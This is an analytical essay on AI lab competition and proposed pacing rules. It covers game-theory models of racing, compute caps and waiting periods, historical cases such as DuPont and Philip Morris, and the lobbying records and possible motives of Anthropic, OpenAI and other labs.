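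A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. If *e* is 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. A large *μ* means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

The table applies their formulas to teams with an enmity of 1 and a *μ* of 2. It gives the probability of disaster.

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
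|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More competitors usually make the race more dangerous, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Then only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. For example, with *μ* at 8, the probability of disaster is 2.1% for two teams and 1.6% for five. Reducing enmity between teams always lowers the risk, and halving it reduces the 42% in the table to 23%.

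When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level is its lead divided by the enmity between teams, *e*, up to a maximum of 1. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and runs a 70% risk of disaster. If it were any more careful, the second team could gain by cutting its own safety and overtaking it. A team that doesn't know how close its rivals are can't set its safety level this precisely.

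This seems to count against pacing plans, because most of them require labs to reveal more about their progress, which helps their competitors. When Pachocki published OpenAI's perplexity figures, he acknowledged that they give competitors "a clearer picture of where we stand" (quoted in Mowshowitz).

Fudenberg and Koh find that secrecy makes a slowdown harder to sustain. Suppose labs have agreed to advance at half speed, and one secretly races for six months before the others can detect it. It gains a lead worth three months of full-speed progress, and keeps that lead even if everyone else then starts racing. At middling levels of risk, a joint slowdown fails if the delay in detection exceeds a certain length. Embedded evaluators could shorten the delay by revealing a lab's progress on unreleased models.

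The two papers disagree because Armstrong and colleagues let each team choose its safety level only once, with no agreement to keep and no chance to respond to rivals. Without a shared limit, a lab uses information about rivals mainly to judge how careful it can be without falling behind, but under a shared limit it can use the same information to check whether they are complying. A regulator could get most of the benefit with fewer drawbacks by letting evaluators see everything but tell competitors only whether a lab had kept to the limit.

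*Racing to the Precipice* is too simple for its percentages to mean much. Its race has one winner and one finish line, whereas several labs now sell strong models and overtake one another. Only the winning AI can cause a disaster, so nothing like the Hugging Face break-in could happen during the race. Safety always reduces speed at the same rate, although some safety work also makes a model more useful. Armstrong and colleagues themselves suggest adding uncertain information, different levels of enmity and a race that unfolds over time.

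Some experimental evidence suggests that a lab's position in the race affects how much risk it takes. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option, and people also responded to what their opponent had just done. The participants were volunteers playing a game, so this is weak evidence of how a company's board would act. But if falling behind makes people reckless, and a narrow lead can do the same to a leader, a regulator has to consider how a limit changes the distance between labs.

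### Which designs help the leader

Suppose one lab is 9 points ahead of another on Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, and both gain 14 points a year. The follower needs about eight months (9/14 of a year) to reach the leader's current score. If a law halves both labs' pace, the gap is still 9 points, but the follower needs about 15 months (9/7 of a year). The leader then has twice as long to earn back the cost of a model before its competitor can match it.

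A fixed ceiling lets the follower catch up. If the law stops all labs at the leader's current score, the follower keeps gaining 14 points a year and draws level in eight months. If the ceiling is 5 points higher, the leader reaches it in about four months and the follower in about a year.

| Rule | Leader's yearly gain | Follower's yearly gain | Gap after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 14 points | 14 points | 9 points |
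| Everyone at half pace | 7 points | 7 points | 9 points |
| Only the leader at half pace | 7 points | 14 points | 2 points |
| Ceiling at the leader's current score | 0 points | 9 points, then stops | None |

The third rule could come about by accident if a law covered only models above a certain capability and the follower's models were still below it. A lab just behind the frontier would then have a strong reason to support the law.

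A perplexity limit works partly as a ceiling and partly as a rate limit. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov estimates that open-weight reasoning models with the same perplexity still improve 52% as fast as the best open-weight models do overall, mainly because of better post-training. Ivanov is not sure that this applies to the leading closed models. If it does, a leader that reaches the limit slows from 14 points a year to about 7, while the follower continues at 14 until it reaches the limit eight months later. By then the gap in quality has shrunk by about half, from 9 points to just under 5. At the slower pace, the smaller gap still equals about eight months of progress, so the leader is as far ahead in time as before.

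How a cap on research compute affects competition depends on how the law defines the cap. Suppose a large lab has 10 units of compute and a small one has 4, and each spends 60% on capability research. Suppose also, as before, that the pace of research varies with the square root of research compute.

| Rule | Large lab's research compute | Small lab's research compute | Large lab's pace relative to the small lab's |
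|---|---|---|---|
| No cap | 6 | 2.4 | 1.6 times |
| 20% of each lab's compute | 2 | 0.8 | 1.6 times |
| 2 units for each lab | 2 | 2 | The same |

A percentage cap preserves large labs' advantage and rewards buying more chips. A lab that wants to do 4 units of research under a 20% cap needs 20 units of compute in total, which only a very rich company can afford. A fixed limit removes this advantage, so small labs should prefer it, unless they are so small that neither cap would affect them.

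A cap on the share of compute used for research costs least to a lab that has been turning customers away, and most to one that depends on investors and has little to sell. Suppose two labs have 10 units of compute each, and a 20% cap leaves both with 8 for other work. If the first has customers for all 8, it can sell what it can no longer use for research. If the second has customers for only 3, it has to keep paying for the other 5 while it finds another use for them.

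Gan suggests a more unusual way to remove the advantage of speed. If every lab immediately published its discoveries about how to make AI more capable, none could get ahead, and in the model they would slow to the same pace as under the best common rule. Gan recognizes that in practice labs publish late and would keep some work private, and that foreign competitors would read whatever they published. This last problem makes the idea a poor fit for any plan that relies on the American lead over China.

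None of these designs is clearly safest. A ceiling lets the follower catch up, and in *Racing to the Precipice* a leader takes less care over safety as its lead shrinks. A rate limit keeps the follower behind, and the volunteers were most tempted to be unsafe when they were behind. Either limit therefore needs safety requirements alongside it.

### Whether the labs' positions fit their interests

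A lab that cared only about its competitive position would want a rate limit or a percentage cap if it was ahead, and a ceiling or a fixed compute limit if it was behind. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei proposed slowing it. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A rate limit would do this for a leading lab, and the waiting period he later proposed is a kind of rate limit.

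Other parts of his plan fit less well. Capability thresholds would stop the leading lab first, unless its safeguards were also ahead. A waiting period does the most harm to the lab whose new models speed up its research most. Constantin notes that a few weeks before the November essay, Anthropic said it had met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up its research. If Anthropic benefits more from its newest models than its competitors do from theirs, a 60-day wait would narrow its lead.

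We would expect a company slightly behind to prefer capability limits, as OpenAI does. But OpenAI would let a lab pass each limit by showing good safeguards, so a leader would not necessarily have to wait for its rivals. A limit based on perplexity, the measure OpenAI suggests, would shrink a lead in quality but not in time, so it is hard to say which lab it favors. Anthropic's objections to this measure also fit its interests, since a limit on unadjusted perplexity would probably have stopped Anthropic first. But those interests don't weaken its best objection, which is that perplexity misses the gains from reinforcement learning.

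The other companies' reactions are harder to explain by their position in the race. According to Parekh, the heads of four rival companies backed Amodei's September plan within hours. If the plan mainly protected Anthropic's lead, its competitors should have objected. They may have been worried about the danger, expected to be ahead by the time a law passed, or felt free to back a plan that did not yet commit them to anything. Meta's opposition could come from being behind and hoping to catch up, or from thinking the danger is small.

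When a lab proposes a limit that serves its interests, that is weak evidence of its motive, because a sincere leading lab and a cynical one could propose the same rate limit. The theory is more useful for predicting what labs will argue about once a bill includes specific numbers. Labs may agree more easily than the theory implies, because the leading American labs are so closely matched. If a law takes a year to pass, no lab can be sure which design will favor it when the limit begins.

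### What a conditional promise is worth

In the two-lab game, a promise to slow down if the other lab verifiably does, like Anthropic's statement in June, can work without a penalty if both labs make it and each can see what the other is doing. Neither lab can then race alone for long, because the other will respond, so each lab is choosing between a payoff of 3 for slowing together and 2 for racing together.

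Suppose the labs receive the payoffs in the first table every month for two years. If both keep their promises, each gets 3 × 24 = 72. A lab that cheats for *d* months before the other notices gets 4*d* + 2 × (24 − *d*) = 48 + 2*d*. It gets 54 if the other lab notices after three months, and more than 72 only if the other lab takes more than a year to notice. The real advantage of keeping the promise is probably smaller than in this example, because a lab that cheats may keep the lead it has gained.

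In Gan's model, one lab's unconditional restraint reduces the danger much less than a common rule would, because the other labs slow only part of the way and may even speed up. When one of three evenly matched labs slows slightly, the others also slow if the prize for winning is more than three times what a lab has without it, and speed up if the prize is smaller than that. This gives a lab a legitimate reason to attach a condition to its promise to slow down.

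But a lab may never have to act on a conditional promise. If it promises to slow down once every other lab does, it doesn't have to slow down if Meta refuses, if nobody can verify the slowdown, or if antitrust law prevents the labs from agreeing to one. Even a lab that fully intends to race benefits from making the promise, because its payoff is 4 instead of 2 if its rival believes it and slows down. The promise alone is therefore very weak evidence of what a lab will do.

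The condition a lab attaches to its promise greatly affects the chance that the promise takes effect. Suppose a lab has four competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of joining. A promise that requires all four to join takes effect with probability 0.8^4, or 41%. If any three are enough, the probability doubles to 82%. A lab that wants its promise to take effect should therefore say how many competitors have to join, what each has to do and what evidence it will accept, because a vague demand for "verifiable" action lets it reject any evidence later.

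A lab can also make its promise more believable by giving something up before the others act, as Anthropic did with its six-week pretraining delay. At 14 points a year, six weeks of lost progress would be 1.6 points, though the actual loss is probably smaller because the company's other research continues. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, a firm with a small lead slows until its rival catches up, then races again, and ends up only about 1.5% worse off than if it had raced throughout. However, a small sacrifice is weaker evidence that the lab would accept a large one.

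OpenAI and Anthropic have already matched each other once on a small scale. Twelve days after OpenAI published its perplexity figures, Kaplan released Anthropic's, writing that he was "responding in kind". Neither company needed a contract, and each could see at once whether the other had done its part. Slowing down is much harder to observe, but a published baseline would help. Anthropic says it would expect its published compute figures to shift if labs coordinated on pacing. If the other labs slowed down and the research share of Anthropic's compute stayed the same, outsiders would have good reason to think Anthropic had broken its promise.

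## Commercial and political motives, and what the labs' record shows

Competitive position is only one reason a lab might want the government to slow everyone down. It might also want to keep new companies out, spend less on the race, escape lawsuits, head off a harsher law, hire better people or reassure investors. Or its leaders may be frightened. A lab can have several of these motives at once, and different people in it can have different ones, so it is more useful to ask which motive the lab would act on if they conflicted.

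### Why companies ask for rules

The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries usually obtain regulation for themselves and shape it for their own benefit, a pattern now called regulatory capture. This happens because the stakes are unequal. If a rule moves $1 billion a year from 100 million customers to five companies, each customer loses $10 and each company gains $200 million. With that much to gain, the companies will pay people to help write the bill, which hardly any customer will read.

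Steven Salop and David Scheffman argued in *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983) that a company can gain from a rule that costs it money, as long as the rule hurts its competitors more. A compliance cost of $50 million a year is 0.1% of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion, but 10% for one that takes in $500 million. If the smaller company raises its prices or leaves the market, the larger one may get back much more than it spent.

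Bruce Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983) explains how people with selfish motives and people with moral ones can support the same law. Baptists wanted to ban Sunday liquor sales for religious reasons. Bootleggers wanted the ban because they could sell liquor illegally while the shops were closed. The Baptists made the public argument for it. A lab might have both kinds of motive if, for example, a safety researcher fears losing control of AI and a finance director wants to spend less on training. Evidence that a lab would profit from a limit therefore doesn't show that its fears are insincere.

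### DuPont and Philip Morris

DuPont made about a quarter of the world's chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases common in refrigerators and spray cans. After chemists warned in 1974 that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, the company resisted regulation for about a decade, but it promised to stop production if reputable evidence showed a danger to health. In 1986 it endorsed an international limit, and a year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, agreeing to halve CFC use. Early in 1988, three senators asked DuPont to keep its promise. The chairman replied that the evidence did not justify stopping production. Within three weeks, after a scientific panel had reported ozone losses over the northern hemisphere, DuPont announced that it would phase out CFCs completely.

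The company had good commercial reasons to support the treaty. CFCs brought in only about 2% of its revenue, it was developing substitutes that would sell for much more, and a treaty would make its foreign competitors switch too. The public benefited anyway. A 2022 United Nations assessment projected that the ozone layer over most of the world would recover by about 2040.

Philip Morris supported a bill for most of the 2000s to let the Food and Drug Administration regulate cigarettes, and Congress passed it in 2009. The company had about half the American market, and restrictions on advertising and new products tend to protect the brand people already buy. Its competitors called the bill the "Marlboro Monopoly Act". McDaniel and Malone, who studied the company's internal documents in 2005, concluded that Philip Morris also hoped regulation would make it look respectable and help it in court.

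The law did some good by restricting marketing to children and giving the agency power over what cigarettes contain. But it also barred the agency from banning cigarettes or reducing their nicotine to zero. Although both companies were protecting their interests, the most useful difference between the two cases for judging a pacing bill is that the Montreal Protocol reduced the dangerous product, while the tobacco law limited how far a regulator could restrict it. Regulatory capture was also less complete than the competitors feared. The first new products the agency cleared under the law's main route, in 2013, belonged to Lorillard, which had opposed the law.

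### The evidence for fear

The labs say they fear losing control of AI. Amodei's concern predates his company. He writes in his November essay that he began working on AI's risks in 2016, and Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, recalls that Amodei left OpenAI because he feared it did not take the dangers seriously enough.

According to White, Senator Becker, who introduced California's pacing bill, said his talks with AI companies had shown him how "terrified" they are of where AI is heading. What they told him may be better evidence than an essay because it was not meant for the public, though they may still have wanted to persuade him. Even Dave Karpf, one of Amodei's harshest critics, thinks Amodei's concern is genuine.

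When Amodei called for binding rules in June, Axios expected critics to accuse Anthropic of using frightening scenarios as marketing. The accusation has some merit, since customers who hear that a product is dangerously powerful also hear that it is powerful. But such warnings are a risky way to advertise because they give officials a reason to shut the product down. That same month, officials forced Anthropic to switch off two models for 18 days.

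Fear alone may not change what a lab does. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who supports Becker's bill, said that companies know their work could be catastrophic but "are not willing to risk falling behind". Until a rule covers all companies, one that fears catastrophe can therefore behave much like one driven by greed.

### Keeping new companies out

The most common accusation is that big labs want rules only they can afford to follow. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that more regulation would entrench Anthropic and undermine its competitors. The usual reply is that the proposed rules do not apply to small companies. The framework that Amodei and Anthropic published in June covers only models trained with more than 10^25 operations by companies that earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion on AI research.

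In August, Amodei replied to the investor Gavin Baker on X. He wrote that Anthropic tries very hard to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and help smaller competitors. He said California's SB 53 and the earlier SB 1047 completely exempted companies below a certain size. He added that in the version of pacing Anthropic prefers, governments would restrain the very best models but not the companies catching up.

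This is a good answer for most startups, though he overstates the exemption. SB 53 does impose a few duties, including incident reports, on smaller companies that train very large models. Frazier notes that startups dispute whether revenue exemptions spare them the cost of compliance. A startup may have to answer customers' questions about a law that does not apply to it, or plan for when it does.

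The exemption also does little for the companies most likely to displace Anthropic, because a new lab can hardly reach the frontier without spending more than $1 billion on research, at which point the rules apply to it. But a company that size can afford $50 million a year for compliance, which is far less than it spends on chips. So safety rules like these probably add little to the obstacles that already keep most companies away from the frontier.

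In his August reply, Amodei said pacing "hurts the business interests of the frontier labs", but in his September essay he said coordinated pacing would not sacrifice commercial advantage. Both can be true if he meant that the leading labs would keep their positions relative to one another but lose ground to smaller companies. Whether they would depends on which companies the limit slows, and his November outline doesn't make that clear.

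### Spending less on the race

A shared limit could also save labs money, because much of each lab's research spending only offsets its competitors' spending. Cigarette advertising is a close parallel. In 1969, Philip Morris's chairman, Joseph Cullman, told senators that cigarette companies would stop advertising on radio and television if Congress gave them an antitrust exemption. Congress instead banned the ads itself, starting in January 1971. According to Federal Trade Commission figures, cigarette companies' spending on advertising and promotion fell by about 30% that year, while sales kept rising. The ban also ended most of the free anti-smoking messages that broadcasters had been running to balance the ads.

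If a lab spends $10 billion a year on training and experiments, and a limit lets all labs cut that spending by 30% without changing who is ahead, the lab saves $3 billion a year. The savings would come more slowly in practice, because labs sign contracts for chips and data centers years in advance. Under a research compute cap, labs would also use many of the chips to serve customers instead of giving them up.

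A lab with this motive would want a limit on everybody and would ask for antitrust protection, and the labs have done both. But a lab acting only out of fear would do the same, since it cannot slow the others down by itself. After the ad ban, the cigarette companies saved a great deal of money while selling more cigarettes than before, so a limit should be judged by its effect on the danger.

### Investors and share listings

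By September 2026, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf writes that it was telling investors about a potential $30 trillion market and had just made a profit two quarters in a row. He thinks Amodei's commercial ambitions clearly outweigh his fears, because Amodei is "not worried enough to delay going public".

A limit could make a lab's shares more valuable by making a disaster less likely. Suppose a lab earns a steady $10 billion a year, investors want a 10% return, and there is a 5% chance each year that an accident at some lab ends the business. The lab is worth 10/(0.10 + 0.05), or about $67 billion. If a shared limit cuts the yearly chance to 2%, the value rises to about $83 billion. Shareholders would be no worse off even if the limit reduced the lab's profits by up to a fifth.

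However, shareholders in a fast-growing company mostly pay for growth, and a limit might reduce that growth by more than a fifth. A stock market listing also makes it harder for a company to slow down alone, because its share price would immediately reflect what investors thought of the decision. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must weigh the public interest alongside shareholders' profits. This legally allows them to accept such a loss but does not require them to.

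Karpf's point about the listing is weaker than it sounds, because delaying the sale of shares would not by itself slow anyone's research, and a company that believes it must stay near the frontier needs the money. Still, Amodei's resistance to shareholders will probably be tested after the listing, when they can punish him for a delay.

### Lawsuits, investigations and stricter laws

Regulation can also protect a company from lawsuits and stricter state laws. OpenAI has reason to want such protection because California's attorney general is suing it over the Hugging Face break-in and sponsors both of the state's main new AI bills.

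OpenAI has sought such protection before. Wired reported in April 2026 that the company supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would have shielded labs from liability for catastrophic harm they had not caused intentionally or recklessly, if they had published safety reports. Anthropic opposed the bill. Amodei's November proposal would keep companies liable for carelessness even if they had followed the rules, so it is hard to explain as an attempt to escape lawsuits.

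The evidence against Anthropic is its draft federal bill, which leaked in October. It would have overridden state laws on frontier AI, including California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315. Amodei had written in June that Anthropic helped pass all three. According to Hashim, the draft would also have prevented state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, and the Commerce Department could never have set standards for evaluators or for what counts as safe. Only Congress could have strengthened the rules.

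Anthropic had said in June that Congress should override state law only with a federal law at least as strong as Anthropic's own framework, which called for standards for evaluators. The draft bill let evaluators certify themselves, so it did not meet that condition. But it had better security provisions than the rival FRONTIER Act, and it covered automated research.

Anthropic's Anthony Cimino replied that any override of state law should be "scalpel-like". As quoted by Mowshowitz, he said the draft would leave whistleblower rules and ordinary state liability law in place, and that Anthropic had taken its threshold for catastrophic harm from California law. He promised to make the states' role clearer. On December 7, Amodei acknowledged mistakes. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), he said congressional offices had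 asked for the text, his staff had gone further than they were supposed to, and he had not read it himself.

His account may well be true, and it makes the draft a poor guide to his own beliefs. But the draft is good evidence of what the company's lobbyists ask Congress for, and those lobbyists will influence the wording of a law more than his essays will.

Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft to protect itself after a capricious government targeted it. Mowshowitz also thinks Anthropic put its business interests first. Their explanation fits the draft better than a plan to keep out startups, because the draft's most striking provisions restrain the government. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, observes that the episode put Anthropic, long known for promoting safety, on the defensive.

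### Recruitment and reputation

A few hundred researchers can make a large difference to a lab, and many of them care about safety. In his November essay, Amodei says that when a candidate accepts a job at Anthropic because of one of its responsible practices, he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Once a few candidates have done so, he says, those companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice.

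He tells this story to show how good practices spread, but it also shows that Anthropic profits from them. The incentive now also works against the labs. In October the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told Transformer that people who put safety first should leave frontier companies. Anthropic would have found it awkward to oppose pacing after more than five hundred of its employees had signed the July statement.

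This may be the least troubling of the selfish motives, because the company benefits only while its staff believe it, and they can see much more of what it does than outsiders can. This check is weaker for details the staff never see, such as draft legislation.

### What the critics want instead

Beyond the share listing, Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic, that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way, and that the rules it wants for others mostly require things it already does. He also doubts that embedded evaluators can stay independent. He expects evaluators who earn a fifth as much as the Anthropic employees beside them to eventually apply for jobs there, and says that if they earn as much, the money will come from people with a stake in Anthropic. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen's audits of Enron, the energy company that collapsed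 in 2001 after an accounting fraud.

The problem with pay is real, and a public body that hires evaluators with fees from the whole industry would only partly solve it. But Karpf is wrong that Amodei wants the industry to regulate itself. Amodei had been asking since June for a government power to block models, and his September essay called on governments to require embedded evaluators. Karpf also wants the Federal Trade Commission to use its existing powers more aggressively, which would help punish harm to consumers but would not make a lab wait before using a new model for research.

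Conservative critics object more to a company writing its own rules. In the National Review post *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) describes Amodei as asking the government to impose his own proposals on every frontier company. She says they have had "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". That description fits Washington, though several of Amodei's competitors welcomed the September plan.

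*AI's 'Pacing' Obsession Misses Real Political Problem*, a newsletter by Weinberg in The Information, makes a different criticism in its title. A debate about runaway AI could help the labs politically, because lawmakers arguing about recursive self-improvement have less time for lost jobs and electricity bills. Anthropic's record does not fit that motive very well. In June the company published proposals on wage insurance and income support along with its safety framework, and it has promised to cover increases in electricity prices caused by its data centers.

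Amodei says that Anthropic has tried to put "prudence over profit", even when this brought accusations of hype or regulatory capture. He also says it has often given up revenue or part of its lead. Both claims are about conduct, so they can be checked against the company's record.

### Lobbying and campaign money

The labs' public requests and their lobbying have often differed, most clearly at OpenAI. In May 2023, Altman asked the Senate for an agency to license the most capable models. In August 2024, OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests and a way to shut models down, saying such rules should come from the federal government. But the federal policy it proposed in March 2025 was a voluntary partnership that would free companies from state AI laws. If OpenAI had wanted a strong federal law instead of a state one, it would have asked for something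 more demanding.

Anthropic's record is better, but it has flaws. The company got several of the changes it requested to SB 1047, including one that removed the attorney general's power to sue over negligent safety practices before a disaster. Anthropic then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not endorse it. The governor vetoed the bill. Amodei now says the company was "ambivalent". The October draft also made it hard for the government to act before a disaster, so Anthropic's lobbyists have twice been more cautious about that power than its chief executive has been in his essays.

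In 2025, Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 three weeks before it became law, while OpenAI asked the governor to let companies comply by following federal or European rules. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that industry lobbying had weakened the bill. The final version dropped an earlier version's requirement for independent audits from 2030. In September 2026, Anthropic again disagreed with OpenAI and Google, this time over a Massachusetts proposal to make large developers hire independent evaluators every four months, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

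The labs and their leaders have also funded opposing political groups. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife were among the first donors to Leading the Future, a political fund that started in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Its first target was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favor AI safeguards.

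Brockman gave his own money, not OpenAI's, and did so before the summer's incidents. He may have changed his mind by the time he and Altman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of the future. If he has, he can show it cheaply by funding candidates who would write such a limit into law.

### What happened to earlier promises

Both companies had promised to stop or slow down under certain conditions long before 2026.

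| Year | Promise | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | OpenAI will stop competing with another project and help it | The project shares its values, cares about safety and is close to building AI that outperforms people at most work |
| 2023 | Anthropic will pause training | Its safety measures cannot keep up with its models |
| 2025 | OpenAI will keep its safeguards, but may loosen them | A competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards |
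| 2026 | Anthropic will delay development | It believes that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant |

In every case, the company itself decides whether the condition holds, as DuPont did with its promise on CFCs. OpenAI's position has also changed. Its 2018 Charter gave a responsible competitor's success as a reason to stop. Under its 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI could loosen its requirements in response to a reckless competitor's release, provided it announced the change publicly and judged that it would not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm.

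Anthropic changed its promise more abruptly. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its safety measures fell behind, whatever other companies did. The third version, from February 2026, replaced this with the much narrower promise in the table and a list of measures Anthropic recommends for the whole industry. Jared Kaplan told Time that stopping would not have helped anyone while competitors were racing ahead.

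Critics can reasonably say that Anthropic dropped the promise just as keeping it was starting to hurt the company. Anthropic argues that pausing alone achieves little, as the theory of the race also predicts. But a company that gives up a unilateral promise for this reason ought to work especially hard for a binding rule. Anthropic's conduct since then has been mixed. It called for binding rules, circulated the weak draft, and then called for binding rules again. Its voluntary delays count in its favor, since it did not wait for its competitors to delay too.

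### The labs' response to California's bills

California's two main bills of December 7 gave the companies a chance to support actual legislation. Neither Newsweek nor Mowshowitz reported a position from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google in the first two days. That silence doesn't imply opposition, since the companies had little time to read two complicated bills.

Individual employees were quicker to take positions, though none of those named here speaks for his employer. According to Mowshowitz, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI supports both bills, and his colleague Leo Gao is very excited about them. The OpenAI employee who writes as Roon likes AB 1 but has doubts about SB 27's cap on the share of compute used for research. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the bills urgent and said he hoped Google would support them.

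Microsoft came closest to a response. Mustafa Suleyman wrote that governments would have to define the safe frontier for AI "in law" in 2027, and that industry standards alone were not enough. According to Newsweek, a Microsoft paper recommends legal limits on the most dangerous capabilities and graduated safeguards on automated research. These positions go well beyond what the company said in September, but they do not endorse either bill.

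Mowshowitz expects people to call the bills regulatory capture and thinks they would be wrong, because the important restrictions apply only to frontier labs and would put those labs at a disadvantage. He is right about the direct costs.

Anthropic would have trouble objecting to SB 27's coverage, because the bill uses the same thresholds as the company's June framework, 10^25 operations and $1 billion in research spending. The bill also contains a waiting period like the one Amodei proposed a week earlier but leaves its length blank, so Anthropic could ask the legislature to set it at 60 or 90 days. Anthropic has never asked for the bill's other main provision, a cap on research compute, and could oppose it without contradicting itself.

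### Conduct that would tell the motives apart

An action is good evidence of a motive only if a company with a different motive would be unlikely to take it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 50% chance that a lab would put safety ahead of profit when the two conflict. If 90% of such safety-minded labs would endorse a vague statement, but so would 70% of other labs, an endorsement raises the chance only to 56%. If 40% of safety-minded labs would back a bill that would lose them their lead, but only 4% of other labs would, backing it raises the chance to 91%. Two days of silence leaves the chance at about 50%, because nearly every company would stay silent that long.

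A lab's opposition to a bill is harder to interpret, because a sincere company may find real flaws in the bill. The changes the lab asks for are more revealing. Lifland and colleagues criticize SB 27 at length, but they still support it, and the main changes they want would make it stricter. A lab could ask for the same changes. If it instead cited the same flaws as a reason to wait for Congress, and then offered Congress a weaker bill, it would seem to be trying to head off regulation.

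| Motive | Conduct that would support it | Conduct that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of losing control | Backing a strict limit that costs the lab its lead | Opposing a limit that matches its own proposals |
| Keeping new companies out | Asking for lower size thresholds or expensive licenses | Accepting limits that bind only the leaders |
| Spending less on the race | Supporting a cap on research but not safety requirements | Offering to put the savings into safety work |
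| Protection from lawsuits | Making immunity a condition of support | Accepting full liability on top of the rules |
| Heading off stricter laws | Supporting a federal law only if it overrides the states | Letting states go further |
| Recruitment and reputation | Strong public statements and weak private drafts | Publishing every draft and amendment it sends to lawmakers |
| Investor confidence | Dropping costly commitments around a share listing | Keeping them when the share price falls |

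The rule Amodei described in August, which would restrain the best models but not those catching up, would be an unusually good test of Anthropic's motives. If Anthropic asked for that wording in SB 27 while it was ahead, it would be asking the state to take away most of its advantage, as in the earlier example where only the leader slowed. OpenAI could make a comparable sacrifice by accepting a waiting period that continues after it has finished its safety work.
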